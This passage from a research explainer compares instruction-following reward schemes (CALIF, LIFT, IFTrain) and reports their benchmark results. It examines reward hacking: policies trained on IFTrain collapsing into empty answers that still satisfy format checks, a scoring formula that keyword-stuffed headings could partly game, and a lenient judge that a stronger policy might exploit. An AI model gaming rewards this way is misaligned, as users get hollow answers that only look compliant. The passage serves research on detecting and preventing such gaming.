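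But likelihood is a weak measure of truth. A fluent recipe that wrongly presents cream cheese as traditional could easily fall between the bounds and earn the full bonus. The upper bound can also give a good answer zero if that answer is more predictable than the reference. This doesn't seem to have mattered much in practice, as bounds estimated from eight reference answers gave similar results. The largest policy in these experiments had eight billion parameters, so it isn't known how well CALIF works on frontier models.

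### Making the request part of the test

Goldstein and colleagues change the training task as well as the reward. In LIFT, the model writes a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. Some constraints concern form, such as writing in German or using "tournament" at least three times. Others specify content, such as tracing the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships. Programs check the form constraints, and a judge that sees only the relevant section checks the content constraints.

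The score, which is also the training reward, is

$$0.1 \times (\text{share of outline checks passed}) + 0.9 \times (\text{share of other constraints met})$$

According to the paper, a response that meets every formatting constraint but contains no meaningful document scores close to zero. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because the 90% group includes keyword counts and language requirements as well as content. If a program could check half of that group, a document with the right headings and otherwise only keywords could score 0.55.

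Even so, Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn this shortcut. Throughout training on LIFT-Train, its median answer had between 389 and 534 words, and no sampled answer earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words. On IFTrain, the share of sampled answers that did so rose to 38%. A version of LIFT-Train without outlines also avoided the collapse, which suggests that scoring the content matters more than dividing the document into sections.

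| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

LIFT-Train nearly doubled the score on its own benchmark but added at most 1.1 points on any other. These results are good evidence that it helps models avoid empty answers, but much weaker evidence that it improves instruction following in general.

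The judge is also lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 answers that people had rejected, but rejected only 6 of the 227 that people had accepted. When it had to search the whole document instead of one section, it accepted 68 of the 78. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might learn to exploit that leniency.

### Testing reward models for both

These experiments suggest that downstream tests of reward models should report response quality as well as constraint satisfaction. IF-RLVR beats CALIF by ten points on constraint satisfaction, but only the quality ratings show the drop in response quality that came with that lead. Adding these ratings to best-of-N tests would take little extra work, because a judge can rate each sampled answer once and researchers can reuse the ratings for every reward model.

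Separate averages for constraint satisfaction and quality don't show whether the same answers do well on both. For example, when users ask for recipes without commas, one reward model might pick five complete recipes with commas and five empty answers without them, while another picks five complete recipes without commas and five empty answers with them. Both models have the same constraint satisfaction and about the same average quality, but only the second picks any answers that give users what they asked for. Researchers could also report the share of answers that both meet the constraint and reach a set level of quality.

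The judge that rates quality should preferably be different from the one that supplied the reward, since a policy may have learned the reward judge's preferences. A test is a more useful warning if nobody trains on it, as with Guo and colleagues' traps.

Measuring quality this way would still leave out most of honesty and harm avoidance. Yoon and colleagues' rating prompt lists accuracy as one of five criteria, but the judge can check accuracy only against its own knowledge. An intent check, like a verifier, could fail a justified refusal because the refusal doesn't give the user what they wanted. Rubrics can cover these cases if someone writes the criteria. *AdvancedIF* includes safety constraints in some system prompts, but it deliberately avoids prompts that overlap with factuality or have ambiguous intentions.
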